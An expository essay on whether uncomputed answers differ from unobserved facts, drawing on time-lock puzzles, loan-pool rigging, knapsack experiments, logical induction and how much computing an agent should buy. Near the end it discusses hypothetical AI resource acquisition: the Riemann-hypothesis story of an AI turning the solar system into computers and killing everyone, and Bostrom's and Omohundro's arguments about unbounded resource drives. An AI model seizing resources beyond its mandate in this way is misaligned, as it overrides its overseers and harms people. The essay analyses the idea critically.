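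Hidden facts don't always lead to such a search. In an easier task, the models predicted sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. Each symbol depended only on the one before, according to a table of probabilities. Finzi and colleagues hid part of the table. The models learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Predicting the data therefore required a skill, estimating the hidden probabilities, that the program producing the data never needed.

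The order of the data also matters to an observer with limited computing power. In Shannon's theory, two pieces of data carry the same total information whichever comes first. But someone who sees two large primes can easily calculate their product, while someone who sees the product first can't feasibly find the primes. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists if certain one-way functions exist. In their experiments, models reached the theoretical limit when predicting eight steps of Rule 30 forwards, but consistently fell short of it in reverse.

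A similar effect appears in records of chess games. The data were less predictable for models that saw the final position before predicting the moves than for models that saw the moves first, but the first group also learned more structure. After further training, the first group did about as well as the second on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

The last experiment with Rule 54 compared two ways to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some models predicted it directly, while others produced sixteen rows, each four steps after the previous one, which is closer to simulation. With little computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct models were probably learning patterns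 such as moving structures and the results of their collisions, while the step-by-step models learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly.

If so, an agent with too little computing power to simulate a system has more to learn than one that can simulate it. A catalogue of Rule 54's collisions is useful to the limited agent, as a record of measured proteins is to someone who can't simulate folding, but useless to an agent that can work out each collision from the rule. This supports the view that computation and facts can replace each other. However, the explanation is inferred from the training results, and Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that any rule meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence.

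### Learning without new facts

In the economics paper *Fact-Free Learning*, Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) consider someone who is surprised to notice a regularity in what they have known for some time. The person's beliefs change even though nothing new has happened in the world. Aragones and colleagues observe that all of mathematics consists of this kind of learning.

Aragones and colleagues consider an agent who has a table of data and wants to explain one variable using a few of the others. For example, an economist might have growth rates for many countries, along with a hundred other facts about each, such as schooling, rainfall and trade. Success is often measured by R², the share of the variation in growth that a linear formula based on the chosen variables accounts for. They prove that finding a small set of variables that reaches a given R² is computationally hard.

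Such regularities are easy to miss because there are about 75 million ways to choose five variables out of a hundred, and 17 trillion ways to choose ten. But once a colleague names the right five, the economist can check their R² in seconds. Like new information, the colleague's remark changes her forecasts, and she might reasonably have paid for it, even though her table already implied everything in it.

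The hardness result covers only the worst case, as such results usually do. Forty variables give only 658,008 sets of five, so a computer can check every one quickly. For many tables, an agent that hasn't noticed a regularity could find it with a little more computing. Comparing unperformed computation to missing facts is convincing only when the table is large and shortcuts fail.

### A seller who knows the answer

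Markets can be used to test whether missing computation has the same effects as missing facts. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) begins with the economist George Akerlof's theory of markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Its magazine version gives an example with used cars. A working car is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a worthless "lemon" that looks fine. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and trade stops.

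Arora and colleagues first describe a contract in which the seller's advantage comes almost entirely from computation. The contract contains a thousand-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying two large primes, so he knows the factors and can estimate what the contract is worth. Cryptographers call this kind of secret knowledge, which makes a hard problem easy, a trapdoor. The buyer can see the number but can't factor it. Her problem is computation-limited, because the number determines its factors, but she is in the same position as someone buying a used car from a seller who knows more about its condition.

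Nobody sells contracts like that, so Arora and colleagues also study products based on pools of loans. A bank has many classes of loans, such as loans to people with similar credit scores in the same state. Some classes are lemons, in which every loan defaults, and only the bank knows which classes these are. In the other classes, each loan defaults with probability one half. The bank sorts the loans into pools. For each pool, it sells a product that pays a fixed amount unless too many of the pool's loans default.

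Suppose each of 1,000 pools contains 400 loans, and the product backed by a pool fails if more than 230 of its loans default. In a pool without bad loans, about 200 loans default, give or take ten, so about one product in a thousand fails. If the bank has 8,000 bad loans and spreads them at random, each pool gets about eight and only about four products fail. But if the bank puts sixty bad loans into each of 133 pools, almost half of those products fail, which raises the total to about 65, and the buyer receives less from the same loans.

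The list of which loans are in which pool is public, so a buyer with unlimited computing could rule out this kind of tampering without knowing which classes are lemons. She would check whether any group of classes that might be the lemons appears too often in some set of pools. If there are 4,000 classes, of which up to 80 may be lemons, there are about 10¹⁶⁹ groups of 80. Finding an overused group is a version of the *densest subgraph problem*, for which researchers know no fast method when the tampering is subtle enough. In the small example here, a buyer could notice that the rigged pools share far more classes than chance would produce, but detection becomes difficult with larger portfolios and less blatant tampering.

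Arora and colleagues measure the harm by the *lemon cost*, the drop in expected payout when there are as many lemon classes as possible and the bank places them to its own advantage. Their formulas depend on the number of classes, the number of pools and the size of each pool. The table applies them to a large portfolio with four classes for every pool and 400 loans in each pool, ignoring constant factors. Here n is the expected number of lemon classes.

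| What the bank sells | Lemon cost with honest pools | Lemon cost with rigged pools |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| Products that pay a fixed amount or nothing | n/5 | 2n |
| Products that lose value only after the bank has taken the first losses | n/100 | n/10 |

Economists had argued that pooling loans protects buyers when the seller knows more than they do, and the middle column supports this. But a buyer who can't distinguish honest pools from rigged ones has to allow for the figures in the right-hand column. For the fixed-payment products, these are worse than the figures for buying the loans directly. An honest bank suffers too, because it has no simple way to prove that its pools are honest.

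In this model, the bank also has private information, since it knows which classes are lemons. The buyer's limited computing power increases that advantage but doesn't create it. The result also assumes that the densest subgraph problem is hard in typical cases, which is a more specialised assumption than P ≠ NP. Better algorithms for the problem would reduce the harm that Arora and colleagues calculate.

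The buyer may also be able to avoid the problem. *Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) shows that if sellers must build their products in a certain form, the placement of the lemons only slightly affects the products' value. Arora and colleagues also describe tamper-proof designs for their simplest setting. A rule about how banks form pools can therefore protect a buyer without giving them more facts or computing power. Evidence from real markets will be hard to get, because in some versions of the model nobody can prove tampering even after the losses occur.

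### Prices for uncomputed facts

If missing computation is like missing information, an agent should be able to assign sensible probabilities to facts it hasn't computed. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the results of long computations, and revises them over time.

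It is based on a betting market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of ten cents corresponds to a probability of one tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues require, roughly, that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits.

Suppose a market prices a new statement every day, such as "this long computation ends in a 7", and a share pays a dollar if the statement is true. The answers arrive later, and a tenth of the statements turn out to be true. If the market kept charging fifteen cents, a trader could sell one share a day and make an average of five cents on each, forever. The price therefore has to approach ten cents. If some fast method could pick out the statements more likely to be true, a trader could profit from that too, until prices adjusted. If no fast method can, prices settle near ten cents,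 as they would for bets on rolls of a ten-sided die.

A computation affects beliefs much as an observation does. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes a market that allows for every "world" consistent with what a theorem-proving program has proved so far, under the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". If the program has proved that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most one dollar in total. Some of these worlds are mathematically impossible, like those Hintikka proposed. The agent keeps a world in which the trillionth number ends in a 4 and another in which it ends in a 7, and further computation rules out at least one of them.

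An agent with such probabilities can value a calculation the same way it values a look under the cup. In the ten-dollar bet on whether the trillionth number is odd or even, the calculation is worth five dollars to the agent, the same as the look is worth in the bet on the coin.

The guarantee applies only in the long run. A trader may take any finite amount from the market before the prices improve, and Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion sets no deadline for this. An agent that has to bet today therefore can't use it to judge how good its current probabilities are. Once the theorem-proving program has calculated the digit, the price of the correct value rises towards one dollar, even if nobody has observed anything new.

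## The case that the two remain different

An eavesdropper can't tell whether a general encrypted her message with coin tosses or with the output of a pseudorandom generator, but the general has good reason to care. If she used coin tosses, the message stays secret as long as nobody gets the list of tosses, however fast computers become, whereas someone with enough computing power or a clever enough method could find the generator's seed and decrypt the message.

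The two-gifts test shows the same difference. An agent with unlimited computing could work out the seed, the last digit after the trillion squarings, the shortest tour and the colour of Rule 30's millionth centre cell, but not the general's coin tosses. No real agent has unlimited computing, though, so the case for keeping the two apart has to rest on differences that also matter to agents with limited computing.

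### Nobody can guard a consequence

Suppose an agent spends a week selling tickets on two bets, one on how a coin under a cup has landed and the other on whether the trillionth number in the repeated squaring is odd. Each ticket costs five dollars and pays ten if the buyer is right. The agent would need 32 years to work out the number, so it treats both bets as matters of chance. It can protect itself on the coin by guarding the cup. But a stranger who knows the starting number and the rule, and whose machine is ten thousand times faster, can work out the number in 28 hours. The stranger then wins every bet on it, and the agent loses five dollars on each ticket the stranger buys.

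The agent's probability of one half was reasonable given its computing power, but it made a mistake by offering the bet to people who might have more. Before betting with a stranger on the coin, the agent needs to know whether the stranger has looked under the cup, whereas for the number it needs to know how fast the stranger's machine is. The betting market that Garrabrant and colleagues designed doesn't remove this risk, because its guarantee holds only in the long run and only against traders with polynomial-time strategies.

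The bank's rigged loan pools differ from a bad used car in the same way. Enough computation on the public list of loans would expose the rigging, but no amount of computation on a car advertisement will detect a faulty engine.

This argument is weaker when nobody can do the computation. Trying 10⁷⁷ seeds is far beyond any existing computer, so for now the general's message is as safe with a good generator as with coin tosses. But a mathematician might find a faster method, and then anyone who had kept a copy of the message could read it, whereas no mathematical discovery could make a message encrypted with coin tosses readable.

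### When more samples don't help

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) compares two bets that look the same. In each, the agent chooses three of ten securities, each of which eventually pays one dollar or nothing.

In one of the bets, chance determines the payoffs. Over thirty periods, the agent receives a signal about each security, which is positive with probability 0.7 if the security will pay and 0.3 if it won't. A paying security typically gives 21 positive signals and 9 negative ones. Each positive signal beyond the number of negative ones multiplies the odds by 7/3, so a surplus of twelve gives odds of

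$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{12} \approx 26{,}000$$

to one that it will pay. Before the signals arrive, the odds are even, and no calculation can improve them.

In the other bet, each security corresponds to an item that might go into a backpack, and the security pays if its item belongs to the most valuable selection weighing at most 265. Finding that selection is an example of the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard.

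| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The best selection is items 2, 5 and 8, which are worth 375 and weigh exactly 265. An obvious way to look for it is the *greedy algorithm*, which takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first. Here it takes items 1 to 5, worth 322, and leaves 42 units of weight unused because the lightest remaining item weighs 43.

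Bossaerts and colleagues consider an agent that tries to learn the answer by sampling. It fills the backpack at random, compares the result with the best one so far, and raises its belief in the items of the better one. After thirty samples its beliefs still fluctuate, and it remains unclear which securities will pay. Yet only 82 ways of filling this backpack leave no room for another item, so an agent that listed them all would have the answer in 82 steps.

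Their figures for random sampling appear to be wrong. They put the chance of finding the best selection within thirty samples at about 5%, and say that a 95% chance takes about 400 samples. If each sample has one chance in 82, as they assume, the chance after thirty is about 31%, and a 95% chance takes about 245 samples, which is still about three times as many steps as going through the full list.

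Their conclusion that probabilities are not an appropriate way to represent uncertainty from computational complexity is stronger than the example supports, because the agent in it learns by a crude rule. If the agent crossed off each selection after trying it, it could keep ordinary probabilities and still be certain after 82 steps. The example does support the claim that different actions reduce the two kinds of uncertainty. The agent needs no signals for the backpack, but it does need them for the securities that depend on chance, where listing possibilities won't help.

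Sampling also works well for some computation-limited problems. If someone has stored Rule 30's centre column, an agent can estimate the share of black cells in a long stretch of it by checking a few thousand cells at random. Sampling fails when the answer depends on one rare candidate and checking the others reveals little about where it is.

### Twenty people and eight backpacks

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave twenty people eight knapsack problems on a computer, which added up the values and weights for them. Each person had two attempts at every problem, with a four-minute limit on each attempt, and earned up to four dollars depending on how close the value of their selection came to the best possible value.

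People found the best selection in 37.4% of attempts. They tried about 14 different selections per attempt, while the average problem had 1,381 ways to fill the backpack. Random sampling would have succeeded only about 10% of the time. Most people began much as the greedy algorithm does, then swapped items to look for improvements. Their selections were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a backpack filled at random. As with road tours, a nearly right answer took far less computation than the exact one.

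The researchers rated each problem by k, the number of items that must be chosen correctly before the greedy algorithm can complete the best selection. The problem in the table above has k = 3. If the agent starts with any two of the three right items, the greedy algorithm adds item 1 next and misses the best selection. Bossaerts and colleagues report that success fell from about 77% when k was 0 to about 7% when k was 4. The study had only 20 participants, but an earlier study with 124 had found the same relationship.

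Computational complexity made some of the experiment's problems harder than others. Missing facts can't explain the difference, because people had every fact they needed from the start. Extra effort didn't reliably help. Its average gain soon fell to zero, but people kept searching well past that point. *Not so smart?* used the same eight problems and found that "smart" drugs increased people's effort but lowered its quality.

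The participants also tried very different selections. Each looked at 3.6% of the possible selections on average, while the twenty together looked at 42.1%. They could have done much better by pooling their work, even though they all had the same information about the items. Murawski and Bossaerts add that markets, where prices let people share what they had worked out, did better than prizes or patents in the earlier study.

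### Checking an answer without a new observation

If someone tells the agent that the covered coin shows heads, the agent has to look under the cup or take their word for it. But it can check a claim that items 2, 5 and 8 are worth 375 and fit in the backpack by adding three values and three weights. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* describes a version of the backpack task in which people decide whether any selection that fits reaches a target value. One such selection proves that the answer is yes.

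Checking that no selection is worth *more* than 375 is harder. The agent can find an upper bound by letting the greedy algorithm take a fraction of an item. After taking items 1 to 5, the algorithm fills the last 42 units of weight with 42/75 of item 6, for a total of 380.8. No selection of whole items can be worth more than that. To rule out values from 376 to 380, the agent has to do more work, such as going through the list of 82.

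Participants in the experiment often seem not to have known when they had found the best selection. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31.2% missed it on their second. Some may have forgotten it, but anyone who had recognised it as the best would have had good reason to remember it. An agent can therefore know every fact about a problem and still not recognise the answer.

Checking a long simulation can take as much total work as running it, but many machines can share the checking even when they couldn't share the original run. Whoever ran the trillion squarings could have saved the number reached after every million rounds. These million numbers, of a hundred digits each, would fit into about 40 megabytes. A million machines could then check one stretch each, which would take about 17 minutes at a thousand rounds a second. If the final number is wrong, at least one stretch must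 be wrong too.

### The LCS35 puzzle

The main objection to distinguishing missing facts from missing computation is that each can replace the other. A good example is LCS35, a puzzle that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest set in April 1999 for a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He intended it to take 35 years to solve.

Rivest chose two large prime numbers, p and q, and published their product n, which has about 2,048 binary digits. He also published a number t, about 80 trillion, and asked for

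$$2^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

The solver starts with 2 and then does the same step t times: square the current number and keep the remainder after dividing by n. The final result unlocks a short message.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the design in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996). They first considered encrypting the message with a key that one computer could find by trial and error in the intended time. They rejected this because a thousand computers could divide up the keys and finish a thousand times faster. Repeated squaring doesn't seem to be divisible in this way, although they don't claim to have proved it.

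Rivest himself never had to do the 80 trillion squarings. When one divides successive powers of 2 by n, the remainders eventually repeat in a cycle, and anyone who knows p and q can use the number φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1) to skip whole cycles:

$$e = 2^t \bmod \varphi(n), \qquad 2^{2^t} \equiv 2^e \pmod n.$$

For example, let n be 33, which is 3 × 11, so φ(n) is 2 × 10 = 20. To find the number after ten squarings, the solver first computes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Squaring step by step gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, which also ends at 16. The same shortcut shows that the number after a trillion squarings is 31.

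For the real puzzle, finding e takes about 46 squarings, and raising 2 to the power e takes about 2,048 more. Someone who knows the factors therefore needs about 2,100 steps instead of 80 trillion. Publishing n doesn't reveal this shortcut, because finding φ(n) from n is as hard as factoring n.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. His computer took three years and three months according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), or three and a half years according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019). A second team used chips configured for this one calculation and finished on 10 May after two months. That works out at roughly 15 million squarings a second, compared with Fabrot's 780,000. Both solutions relied on doing each step quickly, because more machines would hardly have helped.

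Anyone who knows the factors can check a claimed result by the short route. Cryptographers have also found a way to check such a result without the factors. In a method that Benjamin Wesolowski published in 2018, the checker picks a random prime ℓ, and the solver returns

$$\pi = 2^{\lfloor 2^t/\ell \rfloor} \bmod n.$$

The checker raises π to the power ℓ and multiplies it by 2 to the power (2ᵗ mod ℓ). If the claimed result is right, the product equals it. A false claim will almost certainly fail this check, provided that a related problem is hard for anyone who doesn't know the factors. The check takes only a few hundred multiplications.

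Rivest's next puzzle requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as the old one, and uses an n of 3,072 binary digits, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). For someone who knows the factors of n, the new puzzle takes only about 50% more steps than the old one.

### What the factors replaced

If Rivest had told Fabrot one of the primes in 2016, that one fact would have saved him more than three years of computing. But everyone already had n, and n has only one pair of prime factors, so the fact followed from what they had. By the two-gifts test, the factors are no more hidden than the answer to the puzzle.

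A version of the puzzle in a 2019 contest made this easy to see. In *Time Capsule*, goulov and ice (2019) describe how they factored its n and used the shortcut to get the answer without waiting for decades. The contest recorded 120 solutions. The n in LCS35 was too large for known methods to factor it faster than the squarings could be done, but the public data determined its factors in the same way.

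Rivest knew the factors because he had started with two primes and multiplied them, which is easy, so he avoided the hard calculation that anyone else would have needed. Other hints pass on the result of a calculation that somebody has finished. Ten binary digits, one for each item, are enough to record which items belong in the best backpack, but someone must first have done the search. By contrast, a useful hint about the covered coin has to come from observing the coin or something else.

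The two also differ because learning a fact can make a computation unnecessary, but no amount of computation can determine a fact that the data don't fix.

Two things can remain different even when one can be exchanged for the other. A household can keep warm by burning more gas or by insulating its roof, and it can work out how much gas a given layer of insulation would save. But if the gas supply fails, only the insulation will still help.

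### Stored tables and advice

A stored table is another form of finished computation. With the 40 megabytes of numbers saved from the trillion squarings, an agent can reach any point in the run with fewer than a million more squarings. The first billion centre cells of Rule 30 take up 125 megabytes, and an agent that has them can look up any of them at once. But each extra digit in the number of steps makes a complete table ten times longer, so a table that reached step 10³⁰ would be impossible to store.

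Complexity theorists study hints of this kind as *advice*, extra data that a program may use for every question of a given length. The advice can't depend on the particular question, because then it could be the answer. Its length may grow only polynomially with the length of the question, which rules out a full table of answers, since there are 2ⁿ questions of n binary digits.

Polynomial-length advice would probably not make NP-complete problems solvable in polynomial time, even if preparing the advice could take unlimited time. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if such advice were enough, many complexity classes that researchers believe to be different would be the same.

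Some hints contain more than the result of a finished computation. Suppose an agent wants to know which of a million programs will ever stop. No algorithm can answer such questions in general, but the agent could answer this one if it were told *how many* of the programs will stop, a number that fits in twenty binary digits. It could run all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, and then it would know that the rest never will. Nobody has a general method for computing that number. This is an exception to the idea that a hint only replaces computing, but it concerns undecidable questions, whereas a finite computation would answer the problems in the middle ground.

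### When measurements replace a quantum calculation

Data from experiments can act as advice too. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, consider a quantum computer that takes a list of numbers, runs a known circuit on them and measures the result. The circuit and the list determine the average measurement. But if an ordinary computer could quickly calculate that average for every circuit, ordinary computers could efficiently solve every yes-or-no problem that quantum computers can, which most researchers doubt.

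However long the circuit is, the result has a simple form. If the numbers in the list are real, it is

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{p}\sum_{l=1}^{p} B_{kl}\,x_k x_l.$$

An agent that has seen enough solved examples can estimate the p² coefficients B without simulating the circuit. To predict new results with an average error of ε, it needs a number of examples proportional to p²/ε². For p = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 10,000 examples.

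The method works only if p is fairly small. A state of thirty quantum bits can hold a list of about a billion numbers, which would mean about 10¹⁸ coefficients. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their example needs about as much data as the model has dimensions. The lecture notes *Quantum machine learning* (2025) draw the same lesson from this example, that training data can make a function predictable even when it is hard to compute.

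Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021), in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems*, later studied a problem that physicists actually face, predicting the properties of a material in its lowest-energy state. The material has m adjustable settings, such as the strength of a magnetic field. The learner receives measurements made at randomly chosen values of these settings. It predicts the properties at new values by taking a weighted average of the measurements, with weights that depend on how the new values differ from those at which each measurement was made.

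This works because the properties change smoothly as long as the material stays in one phase and keeps a gap between its lowest energy and the next. For any fixed error, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with m. A fast method with the same guarantee but no data could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time using random choices. Most researchers think no such method exists, so here measurements replace a computation that is probably infeasible.

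Greater accuracy takes far more data, though. The number of examples grows like m to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error, so halving the error can square the number, such as from a thousand to a million. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this without further assumptions about the material. The returns to data may therefore diminish just as steeply for an agent that replaces computing with data.

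The training data have been described as "a restricted form of randomized advice string". The learner's guarantee is the same whether the examples come from a laboratory or a simulation, which is good evidence that measurement and computation can play the same role in a prediction. But the rules and the settings already fix a material's lowest-energy state, and measuring a real material that has settled into that state saves the agent from calculating it. Biologists likewise avoid a calculation when they measure a folded protein and store its structure for AlphaFold to learn from.

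Data can't always replace computation. *Exponential quantum advantages in learning quantum observables from classical data* (2024) identifies physically relevant tasks for which an agent would still need a quantum computer to analyse the measurements. The proof assumes that classical circuits of polynomial size can't simulate certain quantum processes. Such circuits are as powerful as polynomial-time programs with polynomial-length advice, so the assumption implies that no advice of that length would let these programs simulate those processes.

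### Two questions about any problem

The disagreement is easier to resolve if an agent asks separately whether the data fix the answer and how fast further computing approaches it. The table applies both questions to earlier examples.

| Problem | Do the data fix the answer? | How fast does computing approach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin under the cup | No | Not at all |
| Doubling map at step 50, from twenty binary digits | No | Not at all |
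| Message encrypted with secret coin tosses | No | Not at all |
| Message encrypted with a generator and a 256-bit seed | Almost certainly | Hardly at all, by known methods |
| Total of a thousand bills | Yes | Steadily, within an afternoon |
| Rule 90, one cell at step 1,000,000 | Yes | Almost at once, with the shortcut |
| Last digit after a trillion squarings, if there is no shortcut | Yes | Only at the end of the run |
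| Shortest tour of forty towns | Yes | Usually in about a second, but possibly much more slowly |
| LCS35 | Yes | After 80 trillion steps, or about 2,100 with the factors |
| Shape of a typical protein, given the physics | Usually | Slowly by simulation, quickly with a trained network |
| Next week's weather | Partly | Until errors in the measurements dominate |

The middle ground consists of problems where the data fix the answer but computing it is slow. Its boundary with the easier problems moves whenever an agent gets a faster machine, a better algorithm or a useful hint. LCS35 was in the middle ground for Fabrot but never for Rivest. These changes don't affect whether the data fix the answer. That changes only if the agent observes something new or asks a different question.

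It is useful to keep the two questions apart even when both apply, as in weather forecasting. A forecaster may need more computing, better measurements or both. Time-bounded entropy combines the two sources of uncertainty into a single number, which is useful for judging how well an observer can predict but doesn't show which of these improvements the observer needs.

An agent can't always tell whether its data fix the answer, but it may find out later. If someone breaks the generator, the eavesdropper can try the new method on a stored copy of the message. The method will almost certainly not produce readable English unless the general used the generator.

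## Whether slow returns weaken the incentive to acquire computing

An agent that plans by brute force, with two options at each move, has to double its computing to look one move further ahead. How much computing it will want depends on these slow returns, but also on what looking a move further is worth, what computing costs and what else the agent could buy.

### How much computing to buy

Suppose each further move of foresight is worth v, each step of computing costs k, and the agent has b options at each move. With C steps it can look log_b C moves ahead, so its benefit after costs is

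$$v\log_b C - kC.$$

One more step adds v/(C ln b) to the value of the plan and k to the bill. The agent should keep buying until these are equal, which happens when

$$C = \frac{v}{k\ln b}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad kC = \frac{v}{\ln b}.$$

The amount the agent spends, kC, doesn't depend on the price of computing. With two options per move, it is about 1.44 times the value of looking one move further. If the price falls to a tenth, the agent spends the same amount and gets ten times as much computing, which lets it look log₂ 10, or about 3.3, moves further. The table gives the figures when each further move is worth $100.

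| Price of a billion steps | Steps bought | Spending | Moves ahead | Benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 1.4 trillion | $144 | 40.4 | $3,895 |
| 1 cent | 14 trillion | $144 | 43.7 | $4,227 |
| 0.1 cents | 140 trillion | $144 | 47.0 | $4,559 |

Most of these steps add very little. At one cent per billion steps, looking ahead the first thirty moves costs about a cent. With a tenth of the computing it wants, the agent could look about 40 moves ahead, and its net benefit would fall by $202, or about 5%. An agent can therefore want an enormous amount of computing but lose little by going without most of it.

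Spending on computing stays constant as its price changes only when returns are logarithmic. Suppose a forecaster's calculation takes n³ steps and each additional unit of n is worth the same amount. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the forecaster should buy about 32 times as much, spending about three times as much money.

### Ceilings, other uses and rivals

The formula assumes that each extra move of lookahead is worth as much as the last. If the agent gains nothing from looking more than forty moves ahead, it will buy 2⁴⁰ steps for $11, and a tenfold price cut will only reduce its bill to $1.10.

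The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that even a modest goal may have no such ceiling. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can repeatedly test whether it has 32 that meet the specifications, and each test makes success slightly more certain. Bostrom grants that the returns diminish steeply, and that the agent keeps testing only if it has nothing better to do and testing has no relevant cost. Even a small cost would stop it quickly. If success is worth $1,000, the chance of an unnoticed mistake is 1%, and each test removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, then the first four tests are worth $9, 90 cents, 9 cents and 0.9 cents, so at a cent per test the agent would stop after three.

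Most agents also have other uses for their resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposes dividing them by a "resource balance principle", under which the last unit given to each part of a system should contribute equally to the goal. If the agent in the table could earn two dollars for every dollar it put into something else, it would spend only $72 on computing.

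Slow returns to computing reduce its share of an agent's budget only if the alternatives have faster returns. Suppose each doubling of the agent's computing is worth $100 and each doubling of its spending on sensors is worth $300. The agent should then put a quarter of its budget into computing, however large the budget is.

A small lead can matter a great deal in a contest. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, compares chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The difference gives Komodo an expected score of about 94% per game. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

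Rivals can also make each other spend heavily for no joint benefit. Suppose two agents compete for a $1,000 prize, and an agent's odds of winning grow as the 0.6 power of its computing, roughly the rate in the chess records. When they have equal computing, an agent that buys 1% more raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.15%, which is worth $1.50. It should therefore keep buying until 1% more costs $1.50, which happens when it has spent $150. Its rival does the same, so each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had bought much less.

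Rivals can also reduce the incentive. Bostrom points out that an agent that starts late may find that others have already secured the available resources, and he admits that nobody fully understands how such strategic considerations affect the incentive.

### One exact answer, or a deadline

An agent that needs the last digit after a trillion squarings gets nothing from half the run. If the digit is worth $1,000, the agent should buy the whole run at $900 and none of it at $1,100. A modest price change can therefore take its demand from zero to the full amount, which never happens with logarithmic returns.

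A search for one hidden solution is similar, except that the agent can stop when it finds the solution, on average about halfway through the list. The search is therefore worth starting if the prize exceeds about half the cost of checking every candidate. Each failure makes the next candidate slightly more likely to be right, so the agent should keep going until it finds the solution.

A deadline can make a computation worthless even if it takes few resources. The complexity theorists Lipton and Regan, whom Gwern quotes, give the example of taking a week to compute tomorrow's weather. If the work can be split across machines, the forecaster can meet the deadline by renting more of them. An agent that needs the result of the trillion squarings within a year can't do the same if the rule has no shortcut. At a thousand squarings a second the run takes 32 years, so the agent needs a processor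 about 32 times faster. It might pay a great deal for that processor but nothing for a million ordinary ones, since they wouldn't shorten the run.

### The machine that settles the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known example of an AI seeking unlimited computing power concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. In *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. The entry tentatively attributes the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. A textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits him with a version in which the program takes over the Earth's resources.

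The story depends on several assumptions. The machine must value nothing except settling the hypothesis, or it would weigh a slightly better chance of success against everything it destroys. It must also be able to take the matter with little effort, without anyone stopping it. And the extra computers must improve its chances enough to justify the time and effort of building them.

Brute force would not meet that last condition. By Lloyd's estimate, all the operations the universe can have performed would be enough to try every combination of about 400 binary choices, or every text of fifty characters at eight binary digits each. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis will surely be longer than that. The machine would need a far better method, and a good enough one might not require a solar system's worth of computing. If the hypothesis is false, a long enough calculation would find a counterexample,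 but if it is true and doesn't follow from the machine's axioms, no search for a proof from those axioms would succeed.

The story is still possible, because a machine with no other use for the matter will take it for even a tiny improvement in its chances. Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop it either. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future and expands by sending out self-reproducing space probes. The discount reduces the present value of what a distant probe will gather, but it reduces the present value of the resources used to send that probe just as much.

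Few practical goals resemble the machine's. A delivery company wants a short route by tomorrow morning, and it can use one that is close to the shortest. A doctor has other patients to see. Both have deadlines, other uses for their money and a point beyond which a better answer is worth almost nothing.

Bostrom nevertheless thinks that a very wide range of goals would lead a superintelligent agent without rivals to acquire resources indefinitely. One of his examples is an agent that wants to calculate as many decimals of π as possible. The best methods produce nearly twice as many digits with twice the computing, so the agent's returns aren't logarithmic. If it values every digit equally, the last planet full of computers is worth almost as much to it as the first. Other unlimited goals create less demand for computing. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible needs matter for the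 paperclips, and should turn matter into computers only while that increases the final number of paperclips.

### What an agent can buy instead

A better algorithm is often the best substitute. For the agent in the table, a program fifty times faster has the same effect as a price fifty times lower. The agent still spends $144 on computing but can look 5.6 moves further ahead. Those extra moves are worth $564, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for the program, nearly four times its computing bill, even if it has only this one problem. Omohundro notes that an agent spends resources on such an improvement once and benefits for the rest of its life, so it should look for improvements early.

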